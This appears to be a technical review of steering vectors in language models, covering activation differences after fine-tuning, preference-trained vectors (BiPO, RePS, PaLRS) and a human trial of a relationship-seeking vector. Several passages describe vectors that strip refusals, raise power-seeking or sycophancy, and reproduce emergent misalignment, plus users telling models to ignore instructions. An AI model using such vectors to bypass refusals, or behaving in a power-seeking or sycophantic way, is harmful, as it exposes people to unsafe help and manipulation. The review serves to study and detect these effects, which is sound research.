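Researchers who have both the original and trained models can test whether training shifted the whole model's activations in much the same way on every text. They measure how nearly parallel the activation differences are across texts, and whether adding the average difference to the original model's activations produces the trained behaviour.

### Reading a vector off a trained model

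The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the same texts through the original model and the trained model. Neither model has to generate anything.
2. At one layer, subtract the original model's activation from the trained model's, token by token.
3. Average the differences over the tokens of each text, and then over the texts.
4. Multiply the average by a steering strength $\alpha$ and add it to a model's activations at the same layer.

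Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, write the first three steps as

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \big(h^{\text{trained}}_t(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_t(x_i)\big), \qquad v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

where $x_i$ is text number $i$, $n_i$ is its number of tokens and $N$ is the number of texts. Averaging within each text first gives every text the same weight. Suppose that a text of 10 tokens shifts by (3, 0) on average and a text of 90 tokens by (0, 1). The formula gives (1.5, 0.5), whereas pooling all 100 tokens would give (0.3, 0.9), which is almost entirely the long text's shift.

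The subtraction is meaningful because the trained model started as a copy of the original, so each number in the activations still has roughly the same function in both models. Both models read identical text, so differences in wording or length can't affect the vector.

A vector built this way has a natural unit, unlike a difference-in-means vector from contrasting texts. At $\alpha = 1$, an experimenter adds the average shift that training produced at that layer. A strong effect at $\alpha = 3$ is weaker evidence about what training changed, because the added shift is three times that average.

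Experimenters also choose which texts and tokens to average over, and which model to steer. Adding the vector to the original model tests whether it is enough to produce the trained behaviour, while subtracting it from the trained model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Some researchers instead add the vector to the trained model, which exaggerates the effects of training.

### How nearly parallel the differences are

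Raina and colleagues looked for a common direction in how preference training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two collections of preference pairs, OASST1 and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They recorded last-layer activations before and after training on held-out prompts, then averaged the differences into one vector. The cosine similarity between each prompt's difference and this average was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

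That is very high, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Each prompt's shift is also part of the average it is compared with, but this has little effect, because with 100 unrelated shifts it would produce similarities of only about 0.1.

A cosine similarity of 0.94 still leaves room for differences between prompts. A shift of length 1 at that angle has a component of 0.94 along the average and 0.34 at right angles to it, so about a third of the length of a typical shift, or 12 per cent of its squared length, is particular to the prompt. Raina and colleagues also arranged all the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the total movement lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second was typically less than a tenth of the first, and they conclude that the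 update is effectively of rank one. But a small second singular value doesn't rule out a small separate adjustment for each prompt, because such adjustments would be spread thinly over many directions and no single direction would stand out.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. Raina and colleagues don't report how parallel the shifts would be if the same model were trained in some other way, so part of the agreement may come from fine-tuning in general. The last layer's activation is also used only to determine the next token. If DPO makes a model more likely to open its answers in a certain way, the last activations will shift in similar directions even if the computations behind them changed in different ways for different prompts. In their layer-by-layer analysis, the shifts concentrate in one direction mainly from about layer 22 of 32 onwards.

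Wang and colleagues studied a simpler case and measured further inside the network. One of the models they fine-tuned on scattered observations was trained only on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function identified by a code name, and could afterwards describe the function in words. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single matrix in one layer, and recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about naval history.

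Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. The adapter had 64 directions available but used essentially one, even on naval history. Vectors that point in exactly opposite directions also have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, so the result shows that the vectors lie along nearly the same line, but not that they point the same way. If their signs differ, averaging cancels part of the effect, as in the rank-one case $(a \cdot h)\,b$.

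Wang and colleagues therefore extracted a fixed vector from the adapter, using either the first principal component of its outputs or the average of those outputs after scaling each to length 1. They set the vector's length to the adapter's average output along that direction. On the function task, these vectors matched the adapter when applied in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

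Wang and colleagues trained vectors from scratch on the same function five times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. Many directions can evidently serve the same purpose, which is a reason to prefer vectors taken from the trained model when studying what training changed.

It is unclear how far the finding extends. Wang and colleagues report it for adapters confined to a single layer, chosen because it worked best for the task: layer 22 for a habit of taking risky or safe options, layer 2 for the function $3x + 2$, and layer 15 for the location of Tokyo. Adapters at all layers almost completely failed to generalise on the function and location tasks, so the simple solution was also the only one that worked on those tasks. On the backdoor task, neither the adapter nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had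 a backdoor, so the results don't show whether a vector performs worse than LoRA on that task.

### Whether the average restores the behaviour

Parallel shifts are a geometric finding. Testing whether their common part causes the behaviour requires adding or removing that part and observing how the model behaves.

When Raina and colleagues pushed the original model's activations in the preferred direction, its alignment ratings rose and its toxicity fell until the push reached a moderate strength. At higher strengths, the answers drifted away from the reference responses. When they subtracted a vector from the DPO model's activations, all its alignment scores fell steadily, and at $\alpha \approx 1$ it behaved almost like the model before DPO.

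Neither experiment is as strong as it looks. For the first, they did not use the average activation difference. They used $v = e_w - e_l$, the difference between the output embeddings of a preferred and a rejected token. Adding that to the last activation $h$ changes the gap between the two tokens' logits to

$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot (e_w - e_l) = h \cdot v + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

so a positive $\alpha$ always favours the preferred token, whatever DPO did to the model. Raina and colleagues treat the embedding difference and the average activation difference as the same vector in their conclusion, but nothing in the definitions makes them equal.

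The subtraction test adds little independent support for a different reason: it can hardly fail once the cosine similarities are high. Raina and colleagues describe the subtracted vector as the average over the dataset. If they mean the average activation difference, and the differences are nearly parallel and similar in length, then subtracting it from a DPO activation nearly restores the original activation. Only the output matrix comes after the last layer, and they kept the embeddings fixed during training, so the restored activation must give nearly the original probabilities. The test does confirm that the prompt-specific part of each shift has little effect on the scores. Raina and colleagues also report no random-vector control for either experiment.

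In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested a vector in the middle of the network, with such a control. They studied "caving", in which a model switches to a wrong option because the prompt hints at it, for example by saying that the user thinks the answer is B. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with a version given supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 varied examples. The vector was the average difference in activations between the two models at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, over multiple-choice questions without hints. They added it to the base model at layer 12 with $\alpha = 1$ and tested 120 items that they had not used to build it, though 45 of these shared a question with an item they had used.

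| Model | Share of hinted questions answered with the wrong hint |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 |
| Base model + random vector of similar length | 0.18 |
| Base model + average activation difference | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.78 |

Adding one vector at its natural length to one layer was enough to move the base model slightly past the fine-tuned one. The random vector had no effect, so the direction was responsible. This is much better evidence than a cosine similarity, and it comes from broad training.

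Without a hint, however, the steered model answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Some loss is expected because fine-tuning and steering can express different functions, as Adila and colleagues showed for a layer whose output is added to a running total. The vector probably doesn't represent caving itself, since it came from prompts without hints and the base model already caves when it reads the same questions as plain text. In the chat format, the base model rarely gives a correct answer, so it has few correct answers to abandon. Most likely, the vector makes the base model answer questions in the chat format, and the caving comes from mechanisms the model already had.

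Gupta and colleagues also computed the shift that the same training produced on general prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. This shift raised caving only to 0.28, even though its cosine similarity with the successful vector was about 0.7, which many authors would call strong agreement. They conclude that "the cosine alone therefore tells us little." The same objection applies to the higher cosine of 0.94 that Raina and colleagues found, because the small remainder may contain what matters for a particular behaviour.

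Cao and colleagues applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure answers. They then ran the requests without the answers through the models before and after training, and averaged the activation differences. They added the resulting vectors to the original models with $\alpha = 3$ at two to four neighbouring layers, while the models processed the prompt and for the next three decoding steps.

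The tests used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts). A judge model scored each response for harmfulness and coherence. The table gives the percentage of all prompts that received a response both harmful and coherent. For the original models, this percentage never exceeded 4.4 per cent.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
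|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones in every case. Cao and colleagues see this as a sign that steering is the greater danger. That may be right, because anyone with access to a model's activations could add such a vector. But the results are harder to use as evidence of what fine-tuning did. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models were slightly less harmful than the originals (1.9 against 2.9 per cent, and 0.6 against 2.2), so the vectors can't have been reproducing a harmful effect of fine-tuning.

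The size of the intervention may explain the excess. The average difference at each layer already includes what the layers below it contributed. Adding three times that difference at four consecutive layers therefore produces roughly twelve times the shift that training did, if the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. With $\alpha = 1$ at the first sixteen layers of Qwen3.5 27B, only one response in 313 was both harmful and coherent.

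The tests are also narrower than the name suggests. Both consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they measure failures to refuse. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes such failures from emergent misalignment, because a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

Their most informative experiment is a control that used secure code. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 examples of secure code also weakened its refusals, and the model gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts and 15 per cent of HEx-PHI prompts. Steering the original model with the average difference from that training, at the same layers and $\alpha$, produced no harmful answers. Nearly every response was coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain this result. The control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to make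 a vector harmful, although Cao and colleagues did not match the lengths of the two vectors. It also shows that a fine-tuned model can clearly have a behaviour that the average activation difference does not capture. Secure-code training therefore did not weaken refusals through a shift that the bare coding requests shared and that carried over to other prompts.

Another result is evidence against a single direction, even for insecure code. Cao and colleagues projected the vectors onto subspaces with fewer dimensions and rescaled them to their original length. With one dimension, harmful answers to StrongREJECT disappeared. With ten, they reached 13.4 per cent, and five more dimensions did not increase the rate. The full vectors reached between 23 and 34 per cent in different runs. Cao and colleagues reasonably describe this as approximately low rank, but it is far from rank one.

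### What narrow training leaves behind

Most of these vectors come from models that learned one thing. Such training may leave an unusually simple mark, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined how simple. They collected 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some known peculiarity, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

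- Twenty had learned a false fact from 40,000 synthetic documents, for example that one should bake cakes at 450 degrees.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had acquired a love of cats by training on nothing but sequences of numbers.

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five tokens. The first five tokens of a random web page give almost no information about its content, so any consistent difference there is a bias that the fine-tuned model has on every text.

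They interpreted the five vectors in two ways. First, they converted each vector into a list of related tokens, mainly with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding each vector at every position, at the greatest strength that still gave coherent text, and made ordinary requests, such as for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model trained on risky financial advice responded with a pitch for high-growth stocks. In general, the steered responses resembled the fine-tuning data far more closely than unsteered ones did.

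Minder and colleagues tested this without relying on their own reading of the outputs. They gave the token lists and the steered responses to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on and could ask the models a limited number of questions. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. To score a 2, the description had to identify roughly the right topic or type of behaviour.

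| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the activation differences but could ask no questions did twice as well as an agent that could ask fifty, so the average difference contains information about the training. Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model, which already had the trained behaviour, so their result doesn't show that the difference would give the original model that behaviour.

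They also tested whether the fine-tuned models use the bias. For models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had drifted so far from the original that replacing almost any direction disturbed it. As a control, they used differences between activations at random positions in chat data, because the later layers may not respond to a purely random vector. Replacing the part along these control directions had almost no effect on the Qwen and Llama models.

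The bias looks like overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by giving cakes a higher probability everywhere, and a constant shift is the easiest way to do that. Mixing unrelated web text into the training data should remove this incentive. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact reduced the trace considerably, and with two for every one, the steered responses were close to ordinary ones. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned the false facts nearly as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of unrelated text removed the trace, but the model also learned the facts less well.

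For the models with emergent misalignment, mixing ordinary chats into the training data weakened the trace, a conspicuous constant shift, without eliminating it, while the misaligned behaviour changed little. A vector from a narrowly trained model may therefore mostly encode the topic of the training data, and the behaviour of interest may be a smaller component of the vector or not in it at all.

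This method detected little after broad training. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, the differences were no more informative than the baselines, apart from a few ambiguous tokens in one model. Gupta and colleagues did obtain a vector from broad fine-tuning, but they averaged over the position where a chat model begins its answer to a multiple-choice question, while Minder and colleagues averaged over the opening tokens of web pages. Broad training seems to produce shifts that are consistent within one kind of situation but differ between situations. This would explain the different results, and also why the shift from general prompts barely produced caving. If so, the simplicity that researchers find depends on how varied both the training and their test prompts are.

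Minder and colleagues also varied the layer in two models trained on false facts. The token lists were most relevant at the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse in later layers. A direction can therefore be easiest to interpret at the layer where it is least useful for changing behaviour, which is another reason to be cautious about conclusions based on the last layer.

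### Behaving and believing

Raina and colleagues conclude from their measurements that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". The shifts lie along one direction and are concentrated in the upper layers, and subtracting a vector undoes them. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO changes only which outputs the model favors and leaves its knowledge and concepts intact.

Even if the geometry is exactly as they describe, a change along one direction doesn't show that the model lacks a belief. The function task of Wang and colleagues is a counterexample. The model had seen only numerical inputs and outputs of a function with a code name. Afterwards it could say in words what the function was, and adding one vector wherever the code name appeared was enough to produce this ability. If using a fact in new ways is a sign of believing it, then a change along one direction can amount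 to a change of belief, because later layers can compute a great deal from a simple vector.

The position of the shift doesn't show either whether DPO changed how a model weighs honesty against flattery, deep in the network, or changed only its choice of words. In both cases the model would choose different words, and the activations at the last layer would have to move towards those words in the same way.

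Reversibility is no better as a criterion, because restoring the original weights reverses any training, however deep. A single subtraction at the last layer restores the old outputs, which shows that the difference is compact by that layer but not what produced it.

None of this shows that DPO does change beliefs. Testing that would require defining belief by behaviour that is hard to fake, such as giving consistent answers when a question is rephrased, or drawing the right conclusions in cases that training didn't cover. Minder and colleagues used a modest version of this test for their false facts. They checked whether a model chose the false statement in a multiple-choice question, relied on it in open answers, and judged a false account more plausible than a true one. Raina and colleagues name stability across paraphrases and counterfactual cases as a goal for future training methods,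 but they did not measure it in their DPO model. They also cite studies in which aligned models failed under adversarial prompts or disguised requests. Those failures are better evidence that preference training is shallow than the rank of a matrix is, regardless of how many directions DPO moves the activations in.

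## Vectors trained on preference pairs, and a trial with people

Researchers can apply preference training directly to a vector, without first fine-tuning a model to extract one from. They freeze all the model's weights, add a trainable vector at one layer, and update only that vector by gradient descent. Any resulting change in behaviour must come from a fixed shift, because nothing else in the model has changed.

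### Bidirectional preference optimisation

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), the best-known method of this kind, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They were responding to a weakness in the contrastive vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, which come from activations at an answer letter that the experimenter supplies. Cao and colleagues let Llama 2 continue writing after that letter. In one example, the supplied answer was to keep a discovery of buried gold secret, but the model went on to recommend honesty, even with the contrastive vector added. On harmful requests, this mismatch appeared in every training example. The activation at the letter may therefore reflect an answer in the prompt rather than what the model is about to do.

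BiPO uses complete responses instead, and trains the vector to change how probable they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,[\rho_{dv}(y_T) - \rho_{dv}(y_O)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_{dv}(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x;\ dv \text{ added})}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_T$ a response that shows the target behaviour and $y_O$ one that shows the opposite.
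- $v$ is the steering vector, the only thing that training changes.
- $d$ is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- $\rho_{dv}(y)$ is the log ratio from DPO, with the steered model in place of the trained one and the unsteered model as the reference.
- $\beta$ has the same role as in DPO. Cao and colleagues set it to 0.1.

When $d = 1$, this is the DPO loss. When $d = -1$, the vector is subtracted and the sign in front of the bracket flips, so the loss falls the more subtracting $v$ favours $y_O$.

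The random sign matters because the layers after the vector are non-linear, so a vector that raises the target behaviour when added may not lower it when subtracted. Let $G$ be the difference in square brackets. Suppose one vector gives $G = 3$ when added and $G = 1$ when subtracted, so it favours the target either way, while a second gives 2 when added and −2 when subtracted. If training only adds the vector, the first has the lower loss, 0.55 against 0.60. With both signs, the first vector's average loss rises to 0.65 while the second's stays at 0.60, so training favours the vector that raises the behaviour when added and lowers it when subtracted.

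Training starts from $v = 0$. Each step draws four pairs and one sign, and updates $v$. Because the length of $v$ can grow, $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to the strength used in training, and steering at $\alpha = 2$ extrapolates beyond it.

GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B Chat's responses to open questions from 1 to 4 for various behaviours. The mean score for power-seeking was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.20 at $\alpha = -1$. Steering had a smaller effect on willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest, where the mean went from 1.50 to only 1.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.30 at $\alpha = -1$. With four such vectors, accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within half a percentage point of the unsteered model's.

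The largest effect was on refusals. Adding the trained vector made the model answer 73 per cent of a set of malicious questions, while the model answered none when unsteered or steered with the contrastive vector. Subtracting the trained vector cut the success rate of an automated attack from 16 per cent to zero. But in the training data for this test, the target responses were helpful answers to malicious questions and the opposite responses were stock refusals about a sentence long, so they differed in more than compliance.

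Cao and colleagues also used ordinary DPO to train a rank-8 LoRA adapter for power-seeking. Scaling the vector moved the ratings over a wider range than scaling the adapter, and scaling or reversing the adapter did not give graded control. However, only the vector was both added and subtracted during training. The result may therefore be due as much to the training objective as to any difference between vectors and weights, especially since Ilharco and colleagues had found that subtracting weight differences does reverse behaviour.

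Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, adapted BiPO to imitate 21 human maths tutors. They dropped the random sign and trained one shared vector and a separate positive strength for each tutor. The preferred responses were the tutor's real messages, and the rejected ones came from a model fine-tuned on all the tutors. At full strength, the steered model wrote longer messages. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so long preferred messages can contribute larger margins. A judge model rated the steered messages closer to the tutor's style than unsteered ones in 53.6 per cent of comparisons at the lowest strength and 58.2 per cent at the highest. Overlap with the tutor's wording peaked at half strength and then fell below the unsteered level.

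### Training without a reference model

DPO's comparison with the original model may hinder training when the target behaviour is very unusual. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, give the example of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to programming questions. Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability 100 higher than the answer with the bridge. A vector that narrows this gap to 50 has improved on the original model by 50, which with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the BiPO loss to 0.007. Training then nearly stops, although the model is still overwhelmingly more likely to give the ordinary answer.

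Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), scores the steered model's probabilities directly. Let $y_T$ be a response that contains the concept and $y_O$ an ordinary response to the same prompt. For positive steering, RePS computes

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_T|} \log \pi_{+}(y_T \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_O|} \log \pi_{+}(y_O \mid x)$$

where $\pi_+$ is the model with the vector added at a randomly chosen positive strength, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, which puts both terms on a per-token basis. The weight $\beta^+$ is the amount by which the unsteered model favours the ordinary response, in log-probability, or 1 if that is larger. Concepts that the model would hardly ever mention therefore get more weight. (So the unsteered model still has a role, despite the method's name, but the vector no longer earns credit merely for improving on it.)

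The second half of the objective, $\Delta^-$, swaps the two responses. It doesn't subtract the vector. Instead, it removes whatever part of the activation already points along $v$:

$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{\max(0,\ h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the earlier example, with $h = (2, 4, 4)$ and $v = (2, -1, 2)$, the dot product is 8 and the result is about (0.2, 4.9, 2.2), which has no component along $v$. An activation with no positive component along $v$ stays unchanged, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would change it too. The loss adds $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$ and $-\log\sigma(\Delta^-)$.

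Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept had 72 training pairs. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the final score zero. They chose each vector's strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

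| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, trained to imitate the target responses | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| LoRA of rank 4, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

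Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any vector, except on the smallest model. RePS clearly beat plain imitation on the two Gemma 2 models, but only barely on the Gemma 3 models. LoRA did worse than a single vector on the three larger models, even though it can make the shift depend on the text. Wu and colleagues suspect that a wider search over training settings would have helped it.

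BiPO scored lower than even an untrained difference-in-means vector, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues had found. But Cao and colleagues steered attitudes, for which both responses in a pair are plausible answers to the question, whereas AxBench requires content unrelated to the question. The argument about the reference model implies that BiPO should have trouble mainly with tasks like AxBench's. Wu and colleagues also cite reports that BiPO does poorly on production-sized models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the trial described below used BiPO successfully on a model with 70 billion parameters.

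Vectors suppressed behaviour better than system prompts did when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts and applied them at negative strength to suppress the corresponding behaviour. On Gemma 3 27B under this attack, the RePS vector scored 0.734 for suppression, while a system prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. Without an attack, on ordinary concepts, prompting again scored higher, at 1.258 against 1.031.

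### Vectors for mathematics and code

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) presents PaLRS, a method that uses about a hundred preference pairs and requires no training.

1. Run the preferred and the rejected answers through the model, without the questions, and record the activations at the few template tokens that follow each text.
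2. For each of these positions and each layer between 30 and 90 per cent of the model's depth, compute the difference in means.
3. Keep the difference that has the largest dot product with the average activation on preferred answers.
4. Rescale it to the length of that average activation, and add it at the chosen layer with strength $\alpha$.

After the rescaling, $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector about half as long as a typical activation. The third step does not test behaviour, and a dot product may be large partly because activations are longer in later layers.

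The table shows the share of problems solved in GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) when the model is steered with a vector trained on preference pairs from the same subject.

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
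| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In mathematics, the steered models beat versions trained with DPO or with SimPO, a similar method without a reference model, by 2 to 29 per cent, except that the smallest steered model tied with its SimPO version. DPO and SimPO used up to 10,000 preference pairs. Computing the vector for Llama 3 8B took 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

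These results come from the best settings La Cava and Tagarelli found by searching over strengths and subsets of the data, and were measured on shortened benchmarks with an average error of up to 2 per cent. Choosing the best settings may account for some of the smaller gains. It is also unclear whether the vectors capture a preference for good mathematics in particular, because on OLMo the vector from programming pairs raised the mathematics score to 0.78, slightly above the vector from mathematics pairs. At $\alpha = 1$, where the added vector is as long as the activation, all five models had passed the point at which more steering hurts performance. Mistral and the smallest Llama reached that point at 0.4 to 0.6.

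*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* uses reinforcement learning to train only one vector per layer. The model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer in the required format. On GSM8K, this raised the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score from 1.1 to 70.4 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent when reinforcement learning could change all the weights. The vectors therefore recovered 92 per cent of the gain. They recovered 88 per cent for Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, and for the instruction-tuned Llama, both methods raised the score from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent. The base Llama's low initial score probably reflects its formatting more than its arithmetic, so part of the recovered gain may come from finishing answers in the right form.

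### A vector for relationship-seeking

All these results rest on automatic tests or judge models. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a BiPO vector to study how people are affected by an AI system that tries to form a relationship with them. They define relationship-seeking as a combination of human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and behaviour that builds a bond, such as gradually disclosing more and showing an interest in the user.

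Three language models wrote conversations with paired replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it, and a fourth model filtered them for quality, leaving 15,896 training pairs. Many pairs came from the middle of longer conversations, so that the vector would work whatever had come before. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors at different layers of Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and selected the one that best combined a strong effect with coherent text. It acts at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

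They then compared steering with prompts that asked for equivalent degrees of relationship-seeking. Each unit of $\alpha$ raised a judge model's rating by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 for a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for a prompted GPT-4o. Steering was also harder to undo. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner mid-conversation, ratings of the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points, while those of prompted models fell by 3.9 to 4.5. This is important in an experiment on people, because participants could otherwise undo their assigned condition by asking the model to behave differently.

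In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with $\alpha$, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. Scores on most of the twelve benchmarks stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model's for strengths between −1 and 1. Sycophancy was the exception, rising from 36.9 per cent at $\alpha = -1.5$ to 88.6 per cent at $\alpha = 1.5$. The vector therefore makes the model both warmer and more inclined to agree with the user, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Coherence and benchmark scores also wouldn't reveal a change in the length of replies, which might affect how engaging people find them.

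### The trial

Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 adults from across the UK population, of whom 1,996 had at least one session and 1,820 finished the trial. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each), to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and a follow-up a month later.

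The main comparison is between the model steered at the two positive strengths and the model steered at the two negative ones. It doesn't include the unsteered model. Except where noted, the differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Positive minus negative strengths |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | +7.4 |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) |
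| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or can feel | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
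| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The null result for emotional health is informative because the confidence interval is narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not carry over to their general wellbeing.

The relationship-seeking models also lost some of their appeal over time. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of the change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding models. This matters for preference training because preference labels usually record a reaction to a single exchange, when relationship-seeking models are most appealing.

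Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, grew by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and faster at higher strengths. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting becoming separate from liking, as it does in some addictions. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the average effects. The increase came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may partly reflect the study ending. Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, however slightly, and 23 per cent wanted the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one ($p = 0.025$, one-sided).

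Repetition made a difference, as a single session had no detectable effect a month later on intentions to seek AI companionship or on the belief that AI is conscious. Participants in the four-week trial also had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end, compared with those in the single-session trial, even though this took unpaid time. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two trials.

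### What strength did to people

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in the future all peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$ and were lower at $\alpha = 1$. The table above averages these two strengths, so it understates the effects at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with $\alpha$, so the vector's effect on the model did not weaken at higher values, but people's response to it levelled off and then reversed. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause, and suggest that people recoil from excessive emotion or claims of lived experience in a machine. The calibration study makes incoherent text an unlikely explanation, but excessive flattery is a possible one, because sycophancy rises strongly with the same vector.

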